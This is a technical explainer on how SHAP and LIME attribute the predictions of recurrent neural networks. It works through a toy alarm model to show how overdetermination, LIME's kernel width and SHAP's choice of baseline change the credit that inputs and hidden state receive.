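# SHAP, LIME and the problem of attributing a recurrent model's decisions to its memory

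## Recurrent models, hidden state and what an attribution is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each assigns a number to every feature of the input. If the model scores loan applications, for example, the applicant's income might get a positive number and a missed payment a negative one. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017. In their general form, both need nothing from the model except its outputs on altered inputs, which is a large part of their appeal.

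Attribution is harder for recurrent models, which read a sequence step by step and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The output at each step depends on this stored summary as well as on the newest input. A list of credits for the inputs doesn't show what the model had kept in its hidden state or which part of it led to the output.

People are accountable for decisions that rely on such models. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) aims to explain a recurrent model that flags bank account takeovers, where the event that reveals the fraud may come well before the payment in question. DeepiCARS, an intensive-care device approved by South Korea's regulator, computes its cardiac-arrest warnings from the patient's record so far (Gim, Lim and colleagues, *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, 2026), so the reason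 for a warning may be something recorded hours earlier. Li, Wu and colleagues trained recurrent agents on mazes and video games, and judge that suitable tools for explaining such agents are still lacking (*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, 2026). In the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro, 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. This mechanism condenses past text into a matrix of fixed size (*STEPQuant*, 2026).

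### How a recurrent model carries the past

Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that step. A recurrent model then has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(h_t).$$

$F$ is the update, the same function at every step. $G$ is the readout, which turns the hidden state into an output or an action. The state usually starts at zero, $h_0 = 0$, as it does in Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*. Writing out three steps gives

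$$y_3 = G\big(F(F(F(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)\big).$$

The output is therefore a function of every input so far, but $x_1$ can affect $y_3$ only through $h_1$ and $h_2$. Everything the model uses from its past has to pass through the state, so if two different histories lead to the same $h_t$, the model will behave identically after both.

The oldest kind of recurrent network computes $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$, where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights and $\tanh$ maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network recomputes its whole state at each step, so the effect of an early input must pass through $\tanh$ again at every later step. Such networks are hard to train on long sequences because the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, mostly shrink towards zero as they pass back through the steps. Chung and colleagues point out that short-term effects then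 hide the long-term ones.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. It has a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, which the network changes mainly by adding to it. It also has gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1. In a common version the equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
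f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate content)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t && \text{(memory cell)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(exposed state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ maps a number into the range from 0 to 1, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The input gate controls how much of the candidate content enters the memory cell. Despite its name, the forget gate controls how much of the old content stays, so a value of 1 keeps everything. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the cell's value stays unchanged for as long as the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0. The output gate controls how much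 of the cell shows in $h_t$. The readout and the next step's gates receive $h_t$ but not the cell itself. Many texts use "hidden state" only for $h_t$, but here it means both $h_t$ and the memory cell, since an LSTM carries both forward.

Starting from $c_0 = 0$ and substituting repeatedly, one can write the memory cell as a sum over everything the network ever wrote to it:

$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{t} f_j\Big) \odot i_k \odot \tilde c_k .$$

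Each later forget gate multiplies the value written at step $k$, so the fraction that survives is the product of those gates. A gate that stays at 0.99 for fifty steps leaves about 60 per cent of the original value, while a gate at 0.9 leaves about 0.5 per cent. Trained networks use the upper end of this range. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and none whose forget gate was consistently below 0.1.

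The sum has one term for each step, but reading those terms as an explanation omits some of the inputs' effects. An input at step $k$ also changes $h_k$, and through it the gates at step $k+1$ and after. An early event can therefore matter a great deal because it opened a gate for a later one, even when its own term has decayed to zero. So the memory trace of an event, meaning the part of the hidden state that carries the event's effect, need not be in the event's own term.

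The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar to the LSTM but simpler. It has no separate memory cell and exposes its whole state to the readout. It uses a single update gate $z_t$ both to erase and to write: $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$, where $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate content.

### Credit, baseline and faithfulness

A post hoc attribution, computed after training, divides credit for one prediction among inputs or internal parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with building explanation into training. It argues that because ordinary training optimises only for prediction and a post hoc method leaves the model unchanged, the quantities in the explanation are not guaranteed to be the ones the prediction depends on.

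For inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the standard form. The model $f$ maps an input $x$ with $d$ features to a single number, and the attribution is a list of $d$ numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Many methods require these to add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The second input, $x'$, is the baseline, which holds the values that replace features the method treats as absent. A model with thirty inputs generally cannot run on twenty-nine, so "without the pulse reading" has to mean "with some other pulse reading". Common choices are zeros, the average over the data, or values drawn from the training set. If the baseline pulse were zero, much of the credit for a reassuring score would go to the patient simply having a heartbeat. DeepiCARS fills in the population median for anything that staff have not yet measured, so the median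 would be a far more sensible baseline for that device than zero.

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements among attribution methods to choices of this sort. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, every attribution method makes assumptions, and a ranking of features means little to a user who does not know those assumptions. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal claim about the world. If a model gives weight to a laboratory value, correcting that value will not necessarily help the patient.

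Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Its example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge will believe it shows how the model made the prediction.

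Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can simply read a network's reasoning off its numbers, even with access to all of them. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One way around this is to build a model so simple that its workings are clear from the start, as *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) does with hand-built LSTMs. In one of them, the internal values had almost reached their limits, and a common method that multiplies each input by its gradient gave every symbol in a short string a score of zero.

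### The alarm model

A still smaller model is enough to show where the trouble lies. At each of three steps an alarm either sounds, $a_t = 1$, or stays silent, $a_t = 0$. At step 3 there is also a query $q$, which is 1 if someone asks whether there has been an alarm and 0 if nobody does. The model is

$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_t = \max(h_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad y = q \cdot h_3 .$$

The hidden state is a single number that goes to 1 at the first alarm and stays there. The readout takes the query as well as the state, which slightly extends $y_t = G(h_t)$. This extension is common in practice. For example, the game-playing agents of Li and colleagues choose their actions from both the current observation and the hidden state.

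The case to explain is $a = (1, 0, 1)$ with $q = 1$. The first alarm gives $h_1 = \max(0, 1) = 1$. There is no alarm at step 2, so $h_2 = \max(1, 0) = 1$. The state is already 1 when the last alarm arrives, so $h_3 = \max(1, 1) = 1$. The output is $y = 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. The baseline sets every input to 0 and gives an output of 0, so the difference to share out is 1.

The obvious way to share it is to delete one alarm at a time, by setting it to its baseline value, and to see how far the output falls. With the query held at 1, the results are these:

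| Alarms | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), as observed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), first alarm deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), last alarm deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0), both deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting either alarm alone doesn't change the output, so by this test neither alarm mattered. Deleting the query changes the output to 0, so the query would get all the credit for an answer that is about alarms. But deleting both alarms also changes the output to 0. The alarms are an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough without the other.

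The pattern is well known in networks without memory. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates it with a small network whose two inputs are both 1, where setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient-based methods do no better than deletion. Recurrent models are especially prone to the problem because their hidden state is meant to retain past events, so an earlier event has often already had the effect that a later one of the same kind would have.

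### Three questions about one decision

"Why did the model answer 1?" can mean several things, and the alarm model gives a different answer to each.

Attribution can mean identifying which inputs mattered. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature attribution, and it is the kind SHAP and LIME address. For the alarm model, any sensible answer has to give the two alarms some credit, and the deletion test shows that removing one input at a time is not enough to produce such an answer.

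What the state contains is a separate question. In the observed case $h_3 = 1$, which records that at least one alarm has sounded. It does not record which one, or how many, since three of the four rows in the table end in the same state. Researchers often study the contents of larger states with a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations. A probe on $h_3$ would detect a past alarm without error. If nobody asks ($q = 0$), the state is still 1 and the probe still succeeds, but the output is 0 whatever the state holds. Similarly, an LSTM cell can hold information that does not affect the present output because the output gate is closed.

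The remaining question is which part of the state caused this decision. Zhang and colleagues call the general problem of assigning credit to a model's internal parts component attribution, and they show that its methods largely share their techniques with feature attribution: altering something and rerunning the model, taking gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. The direct approach is to intervene by changing an internal activation and checking whether the output changes. With $q = 1$, setting $h_3$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the final state did cause the answer. Setting $h_2$ to 0 has no effect, because the third alarm sets the state back to 1. A claim that "the memory caused the decision" therefore needs to specify the time step.

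For inputs of 0 and 1, the update $h_t = (1 - a_t)\,h_{t-1} + a_t$ gives the same states as the maximum. It is a GRU update in which the alarm acts as the gate and the candidate content is always 1. Under this update, the third alarm replaces what the first one left with a new 1, so the content of $h_3$ comes from the third alarm alone, whereas under the maximum the two alarms are tied. Both updates produce the same output for every sequence of alarms, so a method that only switches alarms on and off and records the output cannot distinguish them.

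## What LIME estimates

Deleting the two alarms one at a time gave neither any credit, because each hid the other's effect. LIME instead deletes random combinations of parts of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a surrogate to the results, a simple formula that imitates the model near that input, and gives the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

### The algorithm

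Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by splitting the input $x$ into parts that a person can recognise, each of which can be present or absent. The parts are words in a text, or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. A vector $x'$ of ones and zeros records which parts are present. The model itself may use different numbers, such as the colour values of single pixels.

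LIME then makes $N$ altered copies. Each copy $z'$ keeps a random selection of the parts and sets the others to zero. LIME converts $z'$ back into an input $z$ that the model can read, by leaving out the missing words or greying out the missing superpixels, and runs the model to get $f(z)$. For a classifier, $f(z)$ is the probability of the class that needs explaining. Each copy also gets a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original:

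$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This function is the proximity kernel and $\sigma$ is its width. With a small $\sigma$, only copies very close to the original count for much. The surrogate $g$ is the solution of

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $G$ is a family of simple models and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and his co-authors use linear surrogates with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so they first run Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and keep $K$ features. They then fit those by weighted least squares. Most of the cost lies in running the model: with 5,000 copies, a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while an image classifier took about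 ten minutes.

A LIME coefficient is roughly the average change in the output when one part of the input goes from absent to present. The average covers the altered copies and gives more weight to those nearer the original. Different alterations or weights give a different average. Kernel SHAP, for instance, runs the same kind of regression with different weights. Because the fit uses only the model's outputs, a coefficient does not identify a cause inside the model.

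### LIME on the alarm model

In the observed case the second alarm is already silent, so there are three inputs to switch off: $a_1$, $a_3$ and $q$. They have only eight on/off patterns, few enough to run them all and avoid sampling. The output is 1 in three of the patterns, those with the query on and at least one alarm on. Least squares with equal weights gives

$$g = -0.25 + 0.25\,a_1 + 0.25\,a_3 + 0.75\,q.$$

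Counting confirms the coefficients. The first alarm changes the output only if the query is on and the other alarm is off, which is one of the four settings of the other two inputs. The query changes the output in three of its four settings. Both alarms now get equal credit, as they should. But if the user asked for a single feature ($K = 1$), Lasso would keep the query and the explanation would leave out the alarms again.

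The alternative update, in which the third alarm replaces what the first one left, gives the same coefficients, but a proximity kernel changes them. Let $D^2$ be the number of inputs switched off. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove that weighting the patterns by the kernel is then equivalent to keeping each input independently with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. For the alarm model, the coefficients become $p(1-p)$ for each alarm and $p(2-p)$ for the query:

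| Kernel width | $a_1$ | $a_3$ | $q$ | Intercept | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.84 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 0.98 |

As the kernel narrows, the result approaches that of deleting one input at a time, which gives all the credit to the query and none to the alarms. The nearest patterns have only one input switched off, and switching off either alarm alone does not change the model's output. The last column shows $R^2$, the share of the weighted variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. It rises to 0.98 as the credit given to the alarms approaches zero.

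### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known evidence that LIME is useful comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and his co-authors trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in old internet discussion groups. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

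To check whether this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject and compared the classifier with a version trained after they had removed many such words by hand. The original scored 57.3 per cent on the web pages and the cleaned version 69.0 per cent. On held-out posts the original scored higher, 94.0 against 88.6 per cent, so anyone relying on test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. Most of the crowd workers who saw explanations from both picked the better one. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words for removal over three rounds, which took a total of about eleven minutes, and the resulting classifiers did better on the web pages.

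These experiments show that LIME can expose a fault that people recognise when they see it, but not that its weights are accurate. The same paper reports a test of accuracy on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any prediction, so that the words each model used were known. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees because, as with the alarms, removing a single word often left the output unchanged.

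### The choice of parts

Words were the right unit for the newsgroup classifier because its fault lay in single words. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar fault in a classifier of scanned documents, which often relied on identification codes printed on the page. The study ran LIME on 60 documents, using either text boxes found by character recognition or ordinary superpixels as the units. With text boxes, the code was the most important unit in 15 documents. With superpixels, it was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The superpixels had merged the small code with the blank paper around it.

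LIME also has the baseline problem, because it must replace each missing part with something. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, took a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83 per cent probability and hid every segment except one. When they filled each hidden segment with its own average colour, the probability was still 77 per cent, partly because the outlines between segments stayed visible. When they used solid black, "Eskimo dog" was not among the top two labels.

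For tables of numbers, LIME's software by default divides each feature into four bins, and a feature counts as present if its value falls in the same bin as the original value. To run the model on a copy, the software turns each bin back into a number by drawing one at random. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) identifies this step as an extra source of randomness. The number of bins can matter even more. In one example in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero, although the model was linear and had not changed.

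### Kernel width

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients LIME should produce when the model is linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's true slope for that feature, so features the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. They tested a model with ten features that computes $10x_1 - 10x_2$, so the first two matter equally. At a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients for those two were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished.

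That analysis measured distance between the raw inputs, whereas the standard software measures it between their on/off versions. In a setting closer to the software's, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* finds that no choice of width can cancel a linear model's coefficients in this way. For text, though, the width can change whether a word counts for or against a prediction. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explained one prediction at a range of widths and found that the word "came" counted against it at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default is 0.25. They knew of no principled way to choose the width, and *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the question as unsettled.

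The alarm model suggests why a general rule for choosing the kernel width is hard to find. A wide kernel includes behaviour far from the case being explained, but with a narrow one, LIME assigns little or no importance to any input that another input can replace.

### Sampling variance

Two runs of LIME on the same prediction can differ because each draws its own random copies. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that for text the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, so drawing more copies solves this in principle. But the number their proof requires rises steeply as the number of distinct words increases or the kernel narrows.

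Tan and colleagues explain why narrow kernels are a problem. For an image with 20 superpixels and the default width for images, 0.25, a typical copy is missing half of its superpixels and gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a copy missing just one gets about $10^{-7}$, and only about 2 in 100,000 random copies are that close to the original. Almost all the computation therefore goes into copies with almost no weight, and the small penalty that LIME's software places on large coefficients dominates the fit. In one of their examples, the superpixels selected in two runs of over 16,000 copies each overlapped by less than 40 per cent. They propose drawing the copies close to the original from the start, keeping each part with the probability $p$ given above. This is meant to estimate the same coefficients and needs far fewer copies.

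LIME's stability in practice depends on the task. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) reran LIME on 120 predictions of a model that estimates from 12 census features whether a person earns over $50,000. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, and the top three features were usually the same. Kernel SHAP reached 0.997, though the two methods had different computing budgets. On the scanned documents, Telnoff and colleagues found average correlations from 0.432 with one kind of superpixel to 0.975 with a plain four-by-four grid.

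*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports better agreement for superpixels. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, the rankings of the ten strongest superpixels had an average concordance of 0.889, where 1 means complete agreement. Telnoff and colleagues ranked all the regions, including many with almost no effect, whose order noise can easily change. The top few features are probably much more reliable than the rest.

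### Non-linear models and measured fit

More samples cannot help if no linear formula describes the model near the input, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start. In the dog photograph, for example, LIME gave the two most important segments weights of 0.4 and 0.3, which suggests the second adds nearly as much as the first. But the probability was 77 per cent with only the first segment visible, and revealing the second raised it to just 81. Like the two alarms, each segment could largely replace the other, and a sum of separate effects can't express this overlap.

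*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that uses features 1 and 2 when a sixth feature is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. If the sixth feature is negative for a given input, features 3 and 4 don't affect the output. LIME can still credit them, because the sixth feature is positive in some of the altered copies of the input. More computation does not remove the problem. Gates in a recurrent network are similar to this kind of switch, but smoother.

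One response is to replace the linear surrogate with a decision tree. A small tree that checks the query first and then each alarm reproduces all eight outputs of the alarm model. Sokol and Flach show that, under certain conditions, a tree surrogate can match the model perfectly on the altered copies. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a closer fit than linear LIME on most of its datasets. But a tree's most direct explanation is a set of rules, and many users want one number for each feature.

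Defenders of LIME can also reply that a poor fit can be detected. LIME already has the altered copies and the model's outputs for them, so the software can compute how well the surrogate matches those outputs and show the result next to the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested this in the original paper. It would often warn users of a poor fit, because in Patel's tests the median $R^2$ was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations had an $R^2$ below 0.5.

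However, a good fit is weaker evidence for an explanation than a bad fit is against it. The alarm model had an $R^2$ of 0.98 when its alarms had almost no credit. Patel also found that rounding people's ages into three broad bands changed the weight on age about three times as much as rerunning LIME did, while the median $R^2$ moved only from 0.545 to 0.544.

A low average error doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is right about the prediction it is meant to explain. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME's surrogates systematically missed the model's output at the input being explained, and that not having to match it sometimes gave them a lower average error. Their own method requires the surrogate to match the model at that input. They then prove that a small average error limits how far the model's output can vary among inputs that the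 surrogate scores the same as the original. With five features in the explanation, the limit is at most 32 times the average error if all on/off patterns are equally likely, and it approaches the average error as the samples cluster around the input.

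## What SHAP estimates

The credit that LIME gives the two alarms depends on a kernel width that the user has to choose. SHAP, which has no kernel width, divides credit by a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work among the participants.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists call the participants players and any group of them a coalition. A function $v$ gives the amount $v(S)$ that each coalition $S$ would earn on its own. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's share is the profit they add, averaged over the groups they might have joined:

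$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the members of $S$, and nobody else, have arrived before player $i$. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average change it makes on arrival, over all $d!$ orders.

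SHAP treats the features as players. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the others are absent. For the alarm model, let "absent" mean 0, as in the deletion test. Then $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains the query and at least one alarm, and 0 otherwise. The silent second step gets no credit, and the other three inputs can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to $a_1$ | Credit to $a_3$ | Credit to $q$ |
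|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_3, q$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3, a_1, q$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_1, q, a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3, q, a_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $q, a_1, a_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $q, a_3, a_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Deleting one input at a time gave each alarm 0 and the query 1. Deletion measures only what an input adds when all the others are present, which is one term of the Shapley sum. An alarm does make a difference when it is added after the query and before the other alarm, which happens in one of the six possible orders.

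Repetition still reduces the alarms' credit. If $n$ alarms had sounded, the query would get $n/(n+1)$, since it fails to complete the pair only when it is added first, and the alarms would share the remaining $1/(n+1)$. With ten alarms, each would get 1/110, even though the answer would have been 0 if no alarm had sounded.

As with LIME, the alternative update gives the same result. SHAP assigns the hidden state no credit under either update unless its units are also players.

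### Three properties and a theorem

The main argument for using Shapley's rule on models comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered explanations that consist of a constant $\phi_0$ plus a credit for each feature that is present, a form that includes LIME's linear surrogates. They wanted such explanations to have three properties:

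- Local accuracy: the constant and the credits add up to the model's output $f(x)$.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets zero credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its credit does not fall.

LIME often lacks the first property. At a kernel width of 1, its intercept and coefficients for the alarm model add up to slightly more than the true output of 1.

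Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that Shapley values are the only credits with all three properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem as stated. A rule that always adds players in the same order, instead of averaging over all orders, also has all three properties. If that order is $q, a_1, a_3$, the first alarm gets all the credit and the last alarm gets none. Ruling this out requires a fourth property, symmetry, which says that two players that add the same amount to every coalition must get the same credit. Symmetry is one of Shapley's original axioms, but Lundberg and Lee had dropped it as redundant. Most users would want it anyway, though the case for it is less obvious for a sequence, whose steps come in a fixed order.

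Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's judgements. In one test, 52 people read about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them got in a quiz. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, so the group earned \$5. The Shapley shares are \$3, \$2 and nothing. The way participants split the money agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. The payout depends on a maximum, as the alarm model's memory does. The test supports SHAP as a fair way to share credit, but because participants knew the rule that produced the money, it doesn't show whether people can learn an unfamiliar model's rule from SHAP values.

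### What "absent" means

The theorem takes the function $v$ as given, and Sarpong and Commey stress that the choice of $v$ stays open. A trained model doesn't come with a $v$. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three common ways to define one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S}) && \text{(baseline)}\\
v(S) &= \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S;\, X_{\bar S})\big] && \text{(marginal)}\\
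v(S) &= \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] && \text{(conditional)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_S$ holds the actual values of the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The baseline version sets the absent features to fixed values $x'$. The marginal version takes their values from randomly drawn cases in the data and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over cases that match $x_S$. Suppose a patient's weight is present and their body mass index (BMI) is absent. The conditional version uses only BMIs that fit the weight, while the marginal version may combine a very low weight with a very high BMI.

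Many researchers call the marginal version interventional. The name can mislead because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the intervention changes the numbers that enter the model, not the things in the world that those numbers describe.

The alarm model shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that in the data each alarm sounds half the time and someone asks half the time, all independently. The average output is then 7/16, so the marginal version has only 9/16 to share out:

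| Absent inputs are | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $q$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| set to 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| drawn from the data | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The silent second step now has negative credit, because silence makes it less likely than usual that an alarm has sounded. Both rows contain exact Shapley values for the same prediction by the same model.

When the features are independent, as they are here, the conditional version gives the same values as the marginal one. When they are correlated, the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi's example has two features, $u$ and $w$, and a model that outputs $w^2$. In nearly all the data $u$ is 1 and $w$ is 1 or 2, equally often. In one very rare case both are 5, and this is the case to explain. The output is 25 and the average output is about 2.5:

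| Features present | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $u$ only | 2.5 | 25 |
| $w$ only | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 |

In the marginal column, $u$ adds nothing and $w$ gets the full 22.5. In the conditional column, knowing that $u$ is 5 is enough to predict an output of 25, because it identifies the rare case. Each feature therefore gets 11.25, even though the model never uses $u$.

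The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional version gave those seven non-zero credit. Continuous measurements cause a further problem. If no one else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, each feature alone identifies the patient, and all features get equal credit. Averaging over similar patients helps, but someone has to decide how similar they must be.

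Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and offered the marginal one as an approximation for independent features. According to Marzouk and colleagues, widely used algorithms such as Kernel SHAP typically compute marginal values instead, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports the same of the most common open-source packages. A user with correlated features who relies on the original definition may therefore misread the software's output.

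Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, don't regard the two versions as a weakness. Correlated features cause similar trouble in linear regression, where several sets of coefficients can predict equally well. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for finding out which inputs a model uses. Conditional values suit other purposes, such as checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through features that correlate with it.

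Sundararajan and Najmi favour the baseline version. They prove a uniqueness theorem for it that refers to the model rather than to $v$, though the theorem needs extra conditions. For example, changing a feature's units must not change its credit. Users can also choose a baseline that suits their purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could use the applicant's real age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

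A carelessly chosen baseline can distort attributions by making them depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a baseline of zeros. For a man's prediction, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the models for the two codings make identical predictions.

These replies justify having several versions, but they also mean that a SHAP value is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. The choice matters even more for sequences, because neighbouring steps are rarely independent.

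### Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP

An exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, and thirty features have over a billion. Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a weighted regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and each coalition gets the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in both cases. For the alarm model with absent inputs set to 0, the constant is therefore 0 and the three credits add up to 1. If each alarm gets $a$, the query gets $1-2a$. The remaining six coalitions have equal weight, and their squared errors add up to $12a^2 - 4a + 1$. This sum is smallest at $a = 1/6$, so the regression gives the same credits as averaging over the six orders.

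The weights become very unequal as the number of features grows. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME's kernel favours only altered copies close to the original, whereas Kernel SHAP gives equally high weight to copies with few features left. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats both methods as approximations of the model near one input that differ in their choice of neighbourhood and error measure.

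Kernel SHAP normally runs the model on a sample of coalitions rather than on all of them. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer model runs than an earlier sampling method to reach the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that any bias in the original estimator disappears as the sample grows. Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact SHAP values are intractable to compute for recurrent networks in general, even with a fixed baseline, so sampling is hard to avoid for these models.

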